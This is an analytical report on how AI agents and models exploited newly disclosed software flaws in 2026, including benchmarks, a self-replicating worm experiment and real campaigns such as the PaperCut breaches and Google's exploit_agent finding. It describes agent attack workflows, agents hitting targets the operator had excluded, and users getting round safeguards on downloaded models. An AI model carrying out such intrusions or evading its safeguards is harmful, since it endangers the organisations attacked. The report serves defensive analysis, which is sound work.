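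The flaws in ExploitBench are old, so memory could have helped. But for one V8 flaw from 2023, Mythos Preview used a method that was new by Lee's account. Its exploit worked almost every time, while public ones worked only some of the time. Lee had once discussed the same approach with someone who had written an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He knew of no public information about it.

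GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, failed to exploit the same flaw. It then recalled another V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to take control. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives this as an example of why Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench may be inflated.

OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on this set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when fewer of its runs hit the turn limit. Sol had scored 78.5% on the original benchmark.

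The drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memory, because the two benchmarks test and score different things. The original counts the best of five attempts and gives credit for partial progress. The new one requires a complete exploit, in official releases of Chrome as well as in V8, and some of its flaws may not allow one. Its 39.0% is also presumably an average over repeated attempts, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 20. The 39% is still the clearest sign that Mythos Preview's results on new flaws were not peculiar to one company's model, though it too comes from a developer testing its own product.

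Scores on ExploitGym have also risen. OpenAI lists 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with reduced safeguards, and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5, compared with Mythos Preview's 17% in May. Extra time may explain part of the increase, because OpenAI ran Astra without a time limit, while Mythos Preview had two hours.

The results against the best-defended systems are less clear. Irregular, a company that tested Astra independently, found that the model's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". But OpenAI reports that in tests led by its own experts, with the safeguards off, Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened".

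## June 2026: a small open model given new advisories

The strongest models in the Firefox and Windows tests run only on their developers' servers, so the developers decide who may use them and can filter what they do. But the developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model for anyone to download. In the 2024 test, eight open models exploited none of the 15 flaws, even when given the CVE descriptions.

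In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU). Most of their paper is about a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, which they tested on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. Three of those machines had flaws newer than the model.

### Three machines with new flaws

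The researchers used the model as released, without further training. They have not named it, so outsiders can't look up its training cutoff. This matters little because the model came out in 2025, at least 98 days before the earliest of the three flaws became public on 8 April 2026.

That flaw is in Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser, and lets a stranger run commands on the server without logging in. The other two, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag (a pair of flaws used together), are in the Linux kernel and let an ordinary user become the administrator. Each machine also had a more ordinary weakness that the agent needed to gain full control (administrator rights).

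| New flaw | Disclosed | Other weakness the agent needed | Attempts that gained full control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marimo | 8 April 2026 | Excessive rights for an ordinary account | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| Copy Fail | 29 April 2026 | A password reused from elsewhere | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Dirty Frag | May 2026 | A password reused from elsewhere | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Total | | | 41 of 67 (61%) |

Because of the second weakness, a failed attempt does not always mean the agent could not exploit the new flaw, since the agent may never have found the password.

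The researchers used a separate program to inspect each machine for signs of a break-in and administrator rights, rather than relying on the agent's logs, which the agent could alter. However, the paper does not describe repeating the attacks on patched machines, which is how CyberGym and the Firefox test linked a success to a particular flaw.

### Stored knowledge and supplied information

Earlier evaluators had mostly dismissed models of this size as too weak for serious attacks. Guan and colleagues suspect that the models reasoned well enough but lacked facts. A model can use knowledge stored during training and text it reads while working, and a small model stores less. In the paper's example, a small model might correctly deduce that a website has a database flaw, then fail because it can't recall the exact syntax for the attack. A larger model may remember the syntax, but the small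 one can also succeed if someone gives it the right reference page.

A training cutoff limits only a model's stored knowledge. A model trained before anyone knew of the Larch flaw (CVE-1900-0417) has no stored knowledge of it, but from 2 April its user can give it the stranger's exploit. The model then needs general skills, such as reading code and using a Linux command line, which go out of date slowly.

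The agent could consult a collection of documents about known vulnerabilities during the test. The machines had no direct internet access, so the result does not show that the agent could have found the right documents on the open web.

### Adapting a known exploit

For the Linux flaws Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, the agent needed only one document, but that document contained publicly available exploit instructions, so the agent was adapting attacks that other people had already worked out. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reports that the worm read security advisories and crafted exploits "from that information alone". That wording wrongly suggests that the model worked out these two attacks from a description.

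The Dirty Frag exploit was probably easy to adapt. A security firm that the paper cites puts the exploit's reliability at nearly 100%, and the agent did best on this flaw. The paper is less clear about what the agent received for Marimo. The Marimo flaw is a missing login check, so even a short description may reveal most of the attack.

The paper reports no attempts on these machines without the documents, which would be the most direct way to measure what the documents contributed. It does include an older Linux flaw, Dirty Pipe, on a machine that the agent also had to enter with a reused password. Dirty Pipe dates from 2022, so the model had probably read about it in training, but the agent gained full control in only 10 of 36 attempts (28%). On the two new Linux flaws together, it succeeded in 28 of 40 attempts (70%).

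The passwords for the new machines may have been easier to find, so these results don't establish that a supplied document helps more than stored knowledge. On a Windows machine where the agent needed only a reused password, it succeeded in just 9 of 40 attempts, so that step could be difficult on its own. The agent may also have had a document about Dirty Pipe.

The test also didn't measure how soon after a disclosure the agent could attack. Guan and colleagues write that their system can take in new vulnerabilities within hours of disclosure, but they don't report how long the agent took on each flaw. Their paper came out in early June, about eight weeks after the Marimo disclosure and five weeks after Copy Fail.

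### Why 61% is not a general rate

Guan and colleagues report a success rate of 44% over all attempts in their main experiments, so the agent seems to have done better on the new flaws than on the rest. The gap looks wider in their results for individual machines, which add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts (34%), or 32% without the three new flaws. The 44% may leave out attempts in which the agent never identified the flaw. If so, the success rate over all attempts would be about 36%, since the agent identified the flaw in 82% of them, and that is close to the 34%.

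This does not mean that new flaws are easier to exploit than old ones, because the other 30 machines include many web applications and Windows systems, which gave this model the most trouble. Some of the 30 also had weaknesses with no ready-made exploit. Success on individual machines ranged from 1 of 54 attempts to 15 of 15.

Results on three machines are weak evidence about new flaws in general, because success rates vary so much between machines. The 67 attempts were repeated attempts on those three machines, where the average success rate is 64%. Across all 33 machines, the rates have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 33% to 96% for the success rate on new flaws. The interval would be 49% to 72% if the attempts were independent tests of 67 different flaws.

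Even this wide interval is valid only if the three flaws are a random sample of new ones, and they are not. By the time the paper came out, attackers were exploiting Marimo and Copy Fail, and Dirty Frag had a public exploit. Most new flaws get much less attention, so an attacker would have less to give the model.

The repeated attempts also make it hard to judge danger from the 61%. Agents skipped a machine once one of them controlled it, so each of the 15 runs probably produced at most one success per machine. If so, agents took over the Dirty Frag machine in all 15 runs and each of the other two in 13. These per-run rates are closer than the 61% to what a patient attacker could expect from seven days on this network.

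However, nobody was defending the network, and its machines had no antivirus software, active firewall or other software that could detect and stop an attack, so the agent lost only time when an attempt failed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence for autonomous adaptation than for covert operation. Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that real networks are harder to attack than a laboratory one because they have inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools.

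### Do small models lack facts or skill?

A later study gives some independent evidence on whether small models mainly lack information. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the open-weight Qwen family on one GPU, in 12 combinations of version, size and numerical precision. Each combination attempted ten CyberGym tasks, three times each. The agent had the source code and a description, as in CyberGym's main test, and had no internet access.

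The models succeeded in 85% of runs on the six easier tasks and 19% on the four harder ones. Two of the easier tasks were trivial because an empty file triggered the flaw. The study required only crashes and did not compare flaws from before and after the models' cutoffs, so it does not repeat the test by Guan and colleagues.

In nearly all the runs whose detailed logs García-Carrasco and colleagues examined, including the failures, the model named the faulty function and correctly explained what was wrong. Runs failed when the model could not turn that explanation into a working input. Similarly, Guan and colleagues found that in 66% of failed exploitation attempts, the agent had identified the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but its code or commands contained errors.

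One of the harder tasks involved GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program. Triggering the crash required a file in a particular image format, which always begins with the same few bytes. In 13 of the 36 runs, the model never got those bytes right, and all 13 failed. It got them right from the first try in 16 runs, and 12 of those succeeded.

A page about the file format would have supplied the missing fact, which supports Guan and colleagues' explanation. But the missing fact was not the only problem. One model submitted 243 files with the same mistake, repeating the same reasoning almost every time. Another made the same mistake 27 times, then, without receiving any new document, inspected its own file, noticed the wrong byte and succeeded on the next try.

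Newer models also did better with the same information. On the harder tasks, version 3.5 of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in one of 12 runs, and version 3.6 succeeded in four. Version 3.8 succeeded in four at full precision, where it often ran out of time, and in eight at a lower precision that let it run faster. An older model can therefore lack the skill to exploit a new flaw even when it is given information about it.

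Larger open-weight models have come closer to the best closed ones. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 solved 157 ExploitGym tasks in a specialised harness, as many as Claude Mythos Preview had solved in May.

### What an attacker could do with an old model

If the finding holds for other flaws, a model's age offers little protection once someone has published working exploit instructions. An attacker could download a model in 2025 and still use it to exploit flaws disclosed in 2027, as long as the model could follow the instructions.

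The model's developer could do little about this. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close an attacker's account, block certain requests or withdraw the model. It has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer, where the user can also get around the model's built-in safeguards. The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026) notes that attackers cannot package the leading Anthropic and OpenAI systems into a worm, because the companies have not released them and they are probably too large for many computers.

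The model in the worm experiments needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Guan and colleagues put the price of recent data-centre GPUs at roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, but they estimate that NVIDIA, the largest maker, shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory to run the model.

Skilled people also prepared the documents and built the harness, which, according to the paper, accounted for much of the success. A criminal with only the downloaded model would not have the same system. But once someone has built such a harness, its users can add new documents without retraining the model.

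The result is better evidence of how many attackers could use a public exploit than of how soon the first exploit appears. Restricting access to the strongest models could therefore still help between a fix and the first public exploit, which was about three weeks in the Larch case. It would help much less after that, when a small model on the attacker's own machine might be enough.

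## August to November 2026: attackers use agents on newly disclosed flaws

In the laboratory tests, researchers set up the targets and nobody defended them. From August 2026, investigators found attackers using AI agents against real organisations, in one case on flaws that had been public for four days.

### PaperCut: 395 organisations in two days

PaperCut is a program that schools and other organisations use to manage and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker published an advisory on two flaws, CVE-2026-81578 and CVE-2026-82078, which attackers had already used as zero-days. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) says PaperCut confirmed the attacks in late August and released emergency patches.

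Another campaign began on 31 August, four days after the advisory. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks through a network of sensors, published a timeline of it. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, used Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The times in the table start from when the attacker created the project's workspace.

| Time elapsed | What the attacker and the agents did |
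| --- | --- |
| 0 | Downloaded the advisory and the software from before and after the patch, then searched for public PoCs and exploits |
| 34 min | Made a first list of possible targets |
| 1 h 10 min | Compared the two versions, developed exploits and tested them on patched and unpatched servers in Africa |
| 1 h 25 min | Identified 462 possibly vulnerable targets with a purpose-built tool |
| 1 h 50 min | Built a private test network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
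| 3 h 55 min | Ran commands on the first real victim's server, in Australia |
| 6 h 15 min | Gained administrator rights over that victim's whole Windows network |
| 17 h 45 min | Launched the main campaign, which reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
| 49 h | Broke into the last of at least 440 PaperCut installations |

The 440 installations belonged to 395 organisations in 48 countries, plus some victims that GreyNoise could not identify. Nearly half were in education, probably because many schools use PaperCut.

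The first exploits appear in the timeline after 70 minutes, but the first success on a real victim came nearly three hours later. In between, the attacker was also building tools, target lists and the test network. In Anthropic's lab test, Mythos Preview needed just under an hour for its first Firefox exploit. PaperCut was probably an easier target because it is a Java web application. Java prevents most of the memory errors that the Firefox and Windows exploits relied on, and compiled Java is fairly easy to turn back into readable code.

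### Who did the work

GreyNoise often uses "the adversary" to mean the person and the software together, so it is only partly clear which of them did what. The person already had a list of 28 countries to avoid, left over from earlier campaigns. After 80 minutes, the software stopped and asked for permission to continue, so someone was supervising at least that part of the work. In the main campaign, hundreds of agents attacked the targets, and on the second day the system found and fixed a bug in its own tools.

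Much of the evidence comes from the attacker's own files. In *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, the security company Blackpoint Cyber describes tracing attacks on PaperCut servers to infrastructure that the attacker had left exposed. The files there cover the whole project, from research on the flaws to repeated rounds of attack. They include timestamped notes of the kind a coding agent keeps to resume its work, listing finished tasks, obstacles, ideas to try next and interruptions by the user. Attack traffic alone would rarely show whether a person or an agent had chosen the next step.

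The agents did not always follow the operator's instructions. GreyNoise reports 20 compromised installations in eight of the 28 countries on the list, including nine in South Africa and one in China. It does not know why this happened.

### What the break-ins achieved

The agents stole passwords or other credentials from 280 of the 440 installations. They gained administrator rights over the whole Windows network at only 12 organisations, or about 3%. Doing so took between five and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one American high school.

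The 3% is not a success rate, because the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in. Once inside, the agents relied on well-known methods, such as using stolen credentials or exploiting two Windows flaws from 2021 that some victims had never patched. A firewall run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attack on a PaperCut server before the agents got in.

The attacker's speed in writing the exploit, under four hours, probably mattered less than it might seem. Every victim's server was still vulnerable at least four days after the advisory, so an attacker who started on 27 August and spent three days writing the exploit could have attacked the same organisations. Any organisation that installed the patch within four days escaped this campaign, though not necessarily the earlier zero-day attacks.

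Huntress, a security company, used models to help build a working exploit within a day of the disclosure. An attacker who had done the same could have launched the campaign earlier, on 28 August, when fewer organisations would have had time to patch.

### Whether the model could have remembered the flaws

GreyNoise does not name the DeepSeek model, so its training cutoff is unknown. But the model was in use on 31 August, and developers need far more than four days to train and release a model, so its training data cannot have included the advisory published on 27 August. The data could have covered the flaws only if another account of them had appeared much earlier.

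The agents could still have looked up the answer, as Rohlf suspected GPT-4 of doing in 2024. One of their first steps was to search for public exploits, and GreyNoise's summary does not include the results. They then compared the two versions of PaperCut and developed their own exploits, which would have been mostly unnecessary if they had found a working one. But they may have found a partial exploit or a write-up that explained the flaws.

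The campaign also matters for the debate about restricting the strongest models, because the attacker managed without Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. The attacker used Codex's tools with a DeepSeek model, so OpenAI's safeguards on its own models did not apply.

### exploit_agent

A person started the PaperCut project and gave permission along the way. On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that apparently didn't need a person to do either for each new flaw. The group, which tracks attackers for Google, calls the system exploit_agent and found it on a server left open to the internet.

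The system ran continuously. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and, according to Hindustan Times, used it against sites still running the old version. It could use several models, some from leading AI companies and others running on the operator's own computers. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for guessing passwords, installing back doors on web servers and removing those left by rival attackers. Records on the server suggest the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

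Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that a comment in a configuration file labels the keys for the models as being "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", so the project may have been an early trial. A second comment is an instruction for whoever is setting up the system to enter the keys in the file and not in the chat, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. That sounds like advice from a chatbot, which may have helped write the file. Both comments are in Russian, which is weak evidence of where the operator comes from.

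Google has not published a measured time from patch to exploit, so the finding does not show how much exploit_agent shortened the time defenders have. Google also has not shown how many of the exploits worked. Cybersecurity360's *Google scopre exploit_agent* notes that the report has no verified list of victims and no count of successful break-ins. The server contained an analysis of how Spectra, a WordPress plugin, controls access. This confirms that the system was examining real software, but not that it found a flaw in Spectra or attacked anyone through it.

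The stolen data proves that the operator broke into something, but not how. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly link the data to an exploit that exploit_agent wrote. The operator could, for example, have guessed passwords, since the server also held scripts for that.

Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at the group, made a stronger claim in an interview for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*. She called it the first case the group had identified in which an attacker used models to automate the whole process, including exploiting the flaw "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". If she is right, at least one of the exploits worked. Google may have unpublished evidence for this, since investigators often withhold details about victims.

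Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* is a single short post that announces the finding and advertises the company's products for defending against such attacks. Its title is hard to reconcile with a forecast from the same report. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in the next three to six months. Both can be true if exploit_agent automated breaking into a website but not everything an attacker does afterwards.

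### How Google's assessment changed during 2026

Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, took a much calmer view in its annual report of 23 March 2026. Mandiant declined to call 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", as quoted by Hindustan Times.

The November report doesn't contradict this, because it covers a later period and a different question. Mandiant was judging whether AI had caused a whole year's breaches, which is a demanding test. Using a chatbot to write phishing emails in 2025 would probably not have met it. Even the PaperCut break-ins are a debatable case, since they also required an experienced attacker and hundreds of unpatched servers. In November the group reported only that it had seen one kind of automation for the first time.

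A statement from early September is closer to a direct comparison. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the previous quarterly report, in which the group said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. Its examples then were more limited. For instance, one Chinese espionage group was experimenting with Claude, Gemini and Codex to write and debug exploit scripts.

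About ten weeks passed between Google's report of "not yet" and its report of "for the first time." But these dates only show when Google reported what it knew, and exploit_agent may have been running before anyone noticed the open server.

### Other attacks

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a case from the summer of 2026 in which an attacker used a program called Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, downloaded public exploit code and tried it on targets, but it mostly failed. It also started a file server in its home directory, which exposed its logs and tools to the researchers.

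University of Texas RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), which appears to describe the same case, follows the agent's decisions after a person gave it a single instruction. The agent first tried Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, but got stuck because the servers lacked the settings the attack required. It estimated that probably none of the 84 live installations could be exploited. It then compared ten groups of products by how widely they were installed and searched the code-sharing site GitHub for popular exploits published in 2026, but ordinary good configuration eventually stopped it.

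This agent relied on exploits that other people had published, as the small model in the worm experiments did with Copy Fail and Dirty Frag. Its case is evidence that agents can pick targets and try recent exploits without help, but not that they can exploit a flaw before anyone else has.

Models can also help attackers work through large numbers of known flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check whether proof-of-concept exploits worked. These tasks are much of the work needed to turn unreliable public code into usable attacks. Google's researchers thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

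By the autumn, attackers no longer had to build their own harness, and several were using free agent programs designed for security testing. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offered guidance on defending against these programs. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them, ARTEX, against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations since at least August. NTN24 reports that attackers used another, CAIRN, against American aerospace targets, and that a platform based on a third, PentAGI, scanned organisations in Asia from late August to early October.

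These programs handle simple vulnerabilities and adjust their attacks to the target's responses. But the published accounts rarely identify the exploited flaws or include the dates they became public. The accounts show that agents have become common in real intrusions, but provide little evidence of how well agents exploit new flaws.

### What real attacks add to laboratory tests

Trevor Horwitz had objected to the worm experiment on the grounds that real networks are harder to attack, partly because of their old systems. Laboratory tests could not answer this objection, but the PaperCut campaign does. Its agents encountered hundreds of real networks and got into many of them. Old systems, which had unpatched Windows flaws from 2021, made this easier.

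However, 440 break-ins through the same two flaws are weak evidence about other flaws. Once an exploit works on one PaperCut server, it will probably work on most others with the same version. The whole campaign therefore counts as one success when estimating how often agents can exploit a new flaw. The same problem reduced KEX-bench's 16 results to the equivalent of about three.

Nobody knows how many other new flaws, if any, the attacker tried that summer and gave up on. Even for PaperCut, we can't calculate a success rate. At one point the attacker had a list of 1,005 possible target addresses, which would make 440 break-ins a rate of 44%. But the list kept changing, and GreyNoise doesn't report how many of the servers were already patched or how often the agents tried each one. Xiao and colleagues could calculate a success rate for Windows because they had chosen their flaws in advance.

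The known cases are also a biased sample. Investigators learned the details of the PaperCut campaign, exploit_agent and the Hermes attack because each operator, or the agent itself, had left files exposed on the internet. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports, and they may have better systems. Google's researchers say today's attack frameworks give up stealth for speed, which makes them easier to catch, but the researchers can only judge frameworks that someone has caught.

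None of the accounts compares the attacker with a similar one working without AI. Attackers were exploiting new flaws on a large scale long before they had agents, and an ordinary script can also attack many servers within seconds. The PaperCut attacker already had experience. GreyNoise had seen the same server take part in attacks on equipment from Citrix, SonicWall and other companies since early July. The agents probably saved this person a lot of work comparing the two versions, repairing tools and adapting to each network, but the timeline does not show whether they saved hours or days.

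## How the time between disclosure and attack has changed

The PaperCut timeline shows how quickly one attacker worked with agents, but not whether attacks in general now come sooner after disclosure than they used to. Several organisations publish statistics on this, some covering hundreds of exploited flaws a year. Their figures differ widely, mainly because they count different flaws and measure the time between different events.

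### Before agents could help

Xiao and colleagues give examples of how long attackers took to exploit disclosed flaws before AI could help them much. WannaCry, a worm that hit computers around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. In 2023, a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in equipment that connects staff to company networks, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 Mandiant analysis, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit.

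The 59 days and the two weeks are not directly comparable, because the first period ends with an attack and the second with the publication of an exploit. The 59 days also don't show how long the exploit took to write, because WannaCry used one that had leaked from the US National Security Agency and was public about a month after the patch. Mandiant's figure is more useful because it covers 25 flaws. Attackers exploited nine of them, or 36%, in less than a month without any help from agents.

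### Mandiant's average and the zero-days in it

Mandiant also publishes a yearly mean time to exploit, counted from the release of the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that on average the first attack came a week before the patch.

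The mean time from patch to first exploitation can be negative only if it includes zero-days, and a few of these can lower it a lot. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year. Two are zero-days, first exploited 30 days before the patch, and eight are n-days, first exploited 16 days after it. The mean is (2 × −30 + 8 × 16) / 10, or about plus seven days. The next year the delays are the same, but five of the ten flaws are zero-days. The mean is now (5 × −30 + 5 × 16) / 10, or minus seven days. It has fallen by about two weeks, although attackers exploited n-days no sooner than before.

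Mandiant's headline figure is a mean that covers both zero-days and n-days, so it can't show how much of the fall since 2018 came from faster attacks on n-days. The number of exploited zero-days has not risen steadily. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), writing for Google, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. But the mean could also have fallen because zero-days make up a larger share of the flaws it covers, or because attackers are using them for longer before anyone notices.

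The mean also depends only on the first attack on each flaw. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, in SharePoint, before the patch, and three more afterwards. The later groups don't affect the mean, although only they could have learned from the patch.

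### How long organisations take to patch

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). It gives the median time to patch a flaw as 43 days, up from 32 the year before.

Those medians cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, as catalogued by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations Verizon studied fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. The 43-day median presumably leaves out flaws that were not fully fixed during the study, so the typical delay for all of them would be longer.

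Another figure from the same project looks much better. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives Qualys's median time from detecting a flaw to closing it as nine days, unchanged from before. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. The two medians may measure different things. Abbasi counts "instances", which probably means one flaw on one machine. An organisation that patches 900 of its 1,000 machines in a week and the last one after six weeks would have a short median by machine, even though the whole job took six weeks.

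Both sets of figures show patching falling behind in 2025. In Qualys's data, 35% of instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024. Abbasi attributes this to the number of instances, which rose by 78% in a year to 527 million. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up. But Verizon also found that the median number of listed flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

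### From two dates to an exposure

How long a system is open to attack depends on both the exploit and the patch. If P is the day its owner installs the patch and E is the day an exploit exists, both counted from the patch's release, then

exposure = max(0, P − E).

The exposure is zero if the patch is installed before the exploit exists. The hospital in the Larch example is exposed for the 18 days between the stranger's exploit and the update.

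The table applies this to Verizon's 43 days and to Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that distributes updates to company computers. Xiao and colleagues say that Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. The last column uses Mandiant's 2025 mean.

| Patch installed | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 1 | Exploit 7 days before the patch |
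| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 7 | 0 days | 6 days | 14 days |
| Day 11 | 0 days | 10 days | 18 days |
| Day 43 | 13 days | 42 days | 50 days |

If an exploit appears on day 1 instead of day 30, the slow organisation is exposed for 29 more days. The organisations on Autopatch go from no exposure to six or ten days of it. Further speed matters much less, because an agent that writes the exploit in an hour instead of a day adds only 23 hours to each exposure.

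Slower patching also increases exposure, even if attackers get no faster. If an exploit exists on day 1, the rise in the median patching time reported by Verizon, from 32 to 43 days, adds 11 days of exposure.

Xiao and colleagues write that Mythos Preview would have finished its eight Windows exploits before any device received the update. The Autopatch figures don't establish this, because they show when 90% of devices have the update, not when the first one gets it. But the exploits took at most 18 hours, so most devices would not yet have had the update.

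The formula needs dates for each flaw, because using average dates can give the wrong answer. Suppose an organisation installs two patches on day 43, and the exploits appear on day 1 and day 100. Its exposures are 42 days and zero, an average of 21 days, but using the average exploit date, day 50.5, would give zero. Subtracting Mandiant's mean from Verizon's median therefore does not give a typical exposure. Verizon also probably counts from when a scanner detects the flaw, not from when the vendor releases the patch.

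### The Zero Day Clock

The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig and endorsed by many well-known people in security. Resilient Cyber reports that the Clock's median time from disclosure to exploit was 771 days for 2018 and 84 days for 2021. *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the mean fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, and that the site's forecast is one hour in 2027 and eventually one minute.

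Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, likes the idea of the project but thinks the chart mostly reflects skewed data. He has a stake in the dispute because he works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with the Clock's sources. Readers can check several of his objections against the site's description of its method.

One page of the site measures the delay until confirmed exploitation, and another measures it until an exploit is available. These events can be months apart, and attackers never use some published exploits. An early version of the Zero Day Clock counted the day someone created a GitHub page for a PoC as the end of the delay. A later version, which Jericho quotes, leaves PoCs out, so figures from different months may not be comparable.

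The start date is also unreliable. The early version used the date the NVD published the CVE record, which can be later than the real disclosure. In the Larch example, the CVE record appeared three days after the patched version. If the first attack on a Larch user had come during those three days, the Clock would have recorded a zero-day, although a patch was already available.

Errors like this may help explain why the Clock has so many zero-days. Jericho reports that the Clock counted 320 for 2024, while VulnDB counted 89. Google counted 78 that year.

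The 2018 delays, by contrast, are too long, because few organisations kept systematic records of exploited flaws at the time and CISA's catalogue did not exist yet. The Clock takes the earliest date in any of its sources as the date of the exploit. If CISA's catalogue is the only source for a flaw from 2018, the Clock will record a delay of years, even if attackers used the flaw within a week. Combined with recent delays that are too short, this makes the fall look steeper than it was.

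The forecast also assumes that the delay shrinks by the same proportion every year. In the early version, the site fitted a curve of the form a · e^(−b(year − 2018)) to the yearly medians. Such a curve will eventually predict a delay of an hour and then a minute, whatever happens to attackers. The method also counts negative delays as zero when it calculates the medians. Tom's Hardware gives the current share of zero-days as 73%, which makes the median zero.

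### Why recent flaws look faster

Jericho does not mention another bias that affects any chart of this kind. A flaw enters the data only after someone has seen an attack on it. For recent flaws, attacks that come long after disclosure haven't happened yet, so the data include only the early ones.

Suppose vendors disclose ten flaws on the same day, and attackers first exploit them after 1, 3, 10, 30, 60, 90, 120, 200, 300 and 400 days. The average delay is 121 days. Someone who calculates the average earlier will get a much lower number, because it will leave out the flaws that attackers haven't exploited yet.

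| Days since disclosure | Attacks seen so far | Average delay | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 4 | 11 days | 6.5 days |
| 100 | 6 | 32 days | 20 days |
| 365 | 9 | 90 days | 60 days |
| 400 | 10 | 121 days | 75 days |

If the time between disclosure and attack stayed the same every year, a chart of it by year of disclosure would still show a steep fall in the most recent year. A year later, the fall would have moved to the new most recent year.

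Tom's Hardware reports that none of the 2026 flaws in the Clock's data remained unexploited after six weeks, compared with about 24% of those from the year before. This is probably because the Clock includes only flaws with a known exploit. A flaw disclosed in March 2026 that attackers first use in 2027 will be missing from the 2026 data until then. The early version of the site does not include this problem in its list of limitations.

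A fairer method is to give every flaw the same amount of time. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, does this using data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. The earlier figures must also be for half-years, because VulnCheck's counts for the whole of 2025 come to 336. By this measure, attacks did not speed up, though the 2026 figure may rise a little as more evidence of early attacks comes in.

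The breakdown in the full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), is less reassuring. It groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation first appeared, so it includes old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use.

| Delay after the CVE record | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, or attacked before the record | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
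| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

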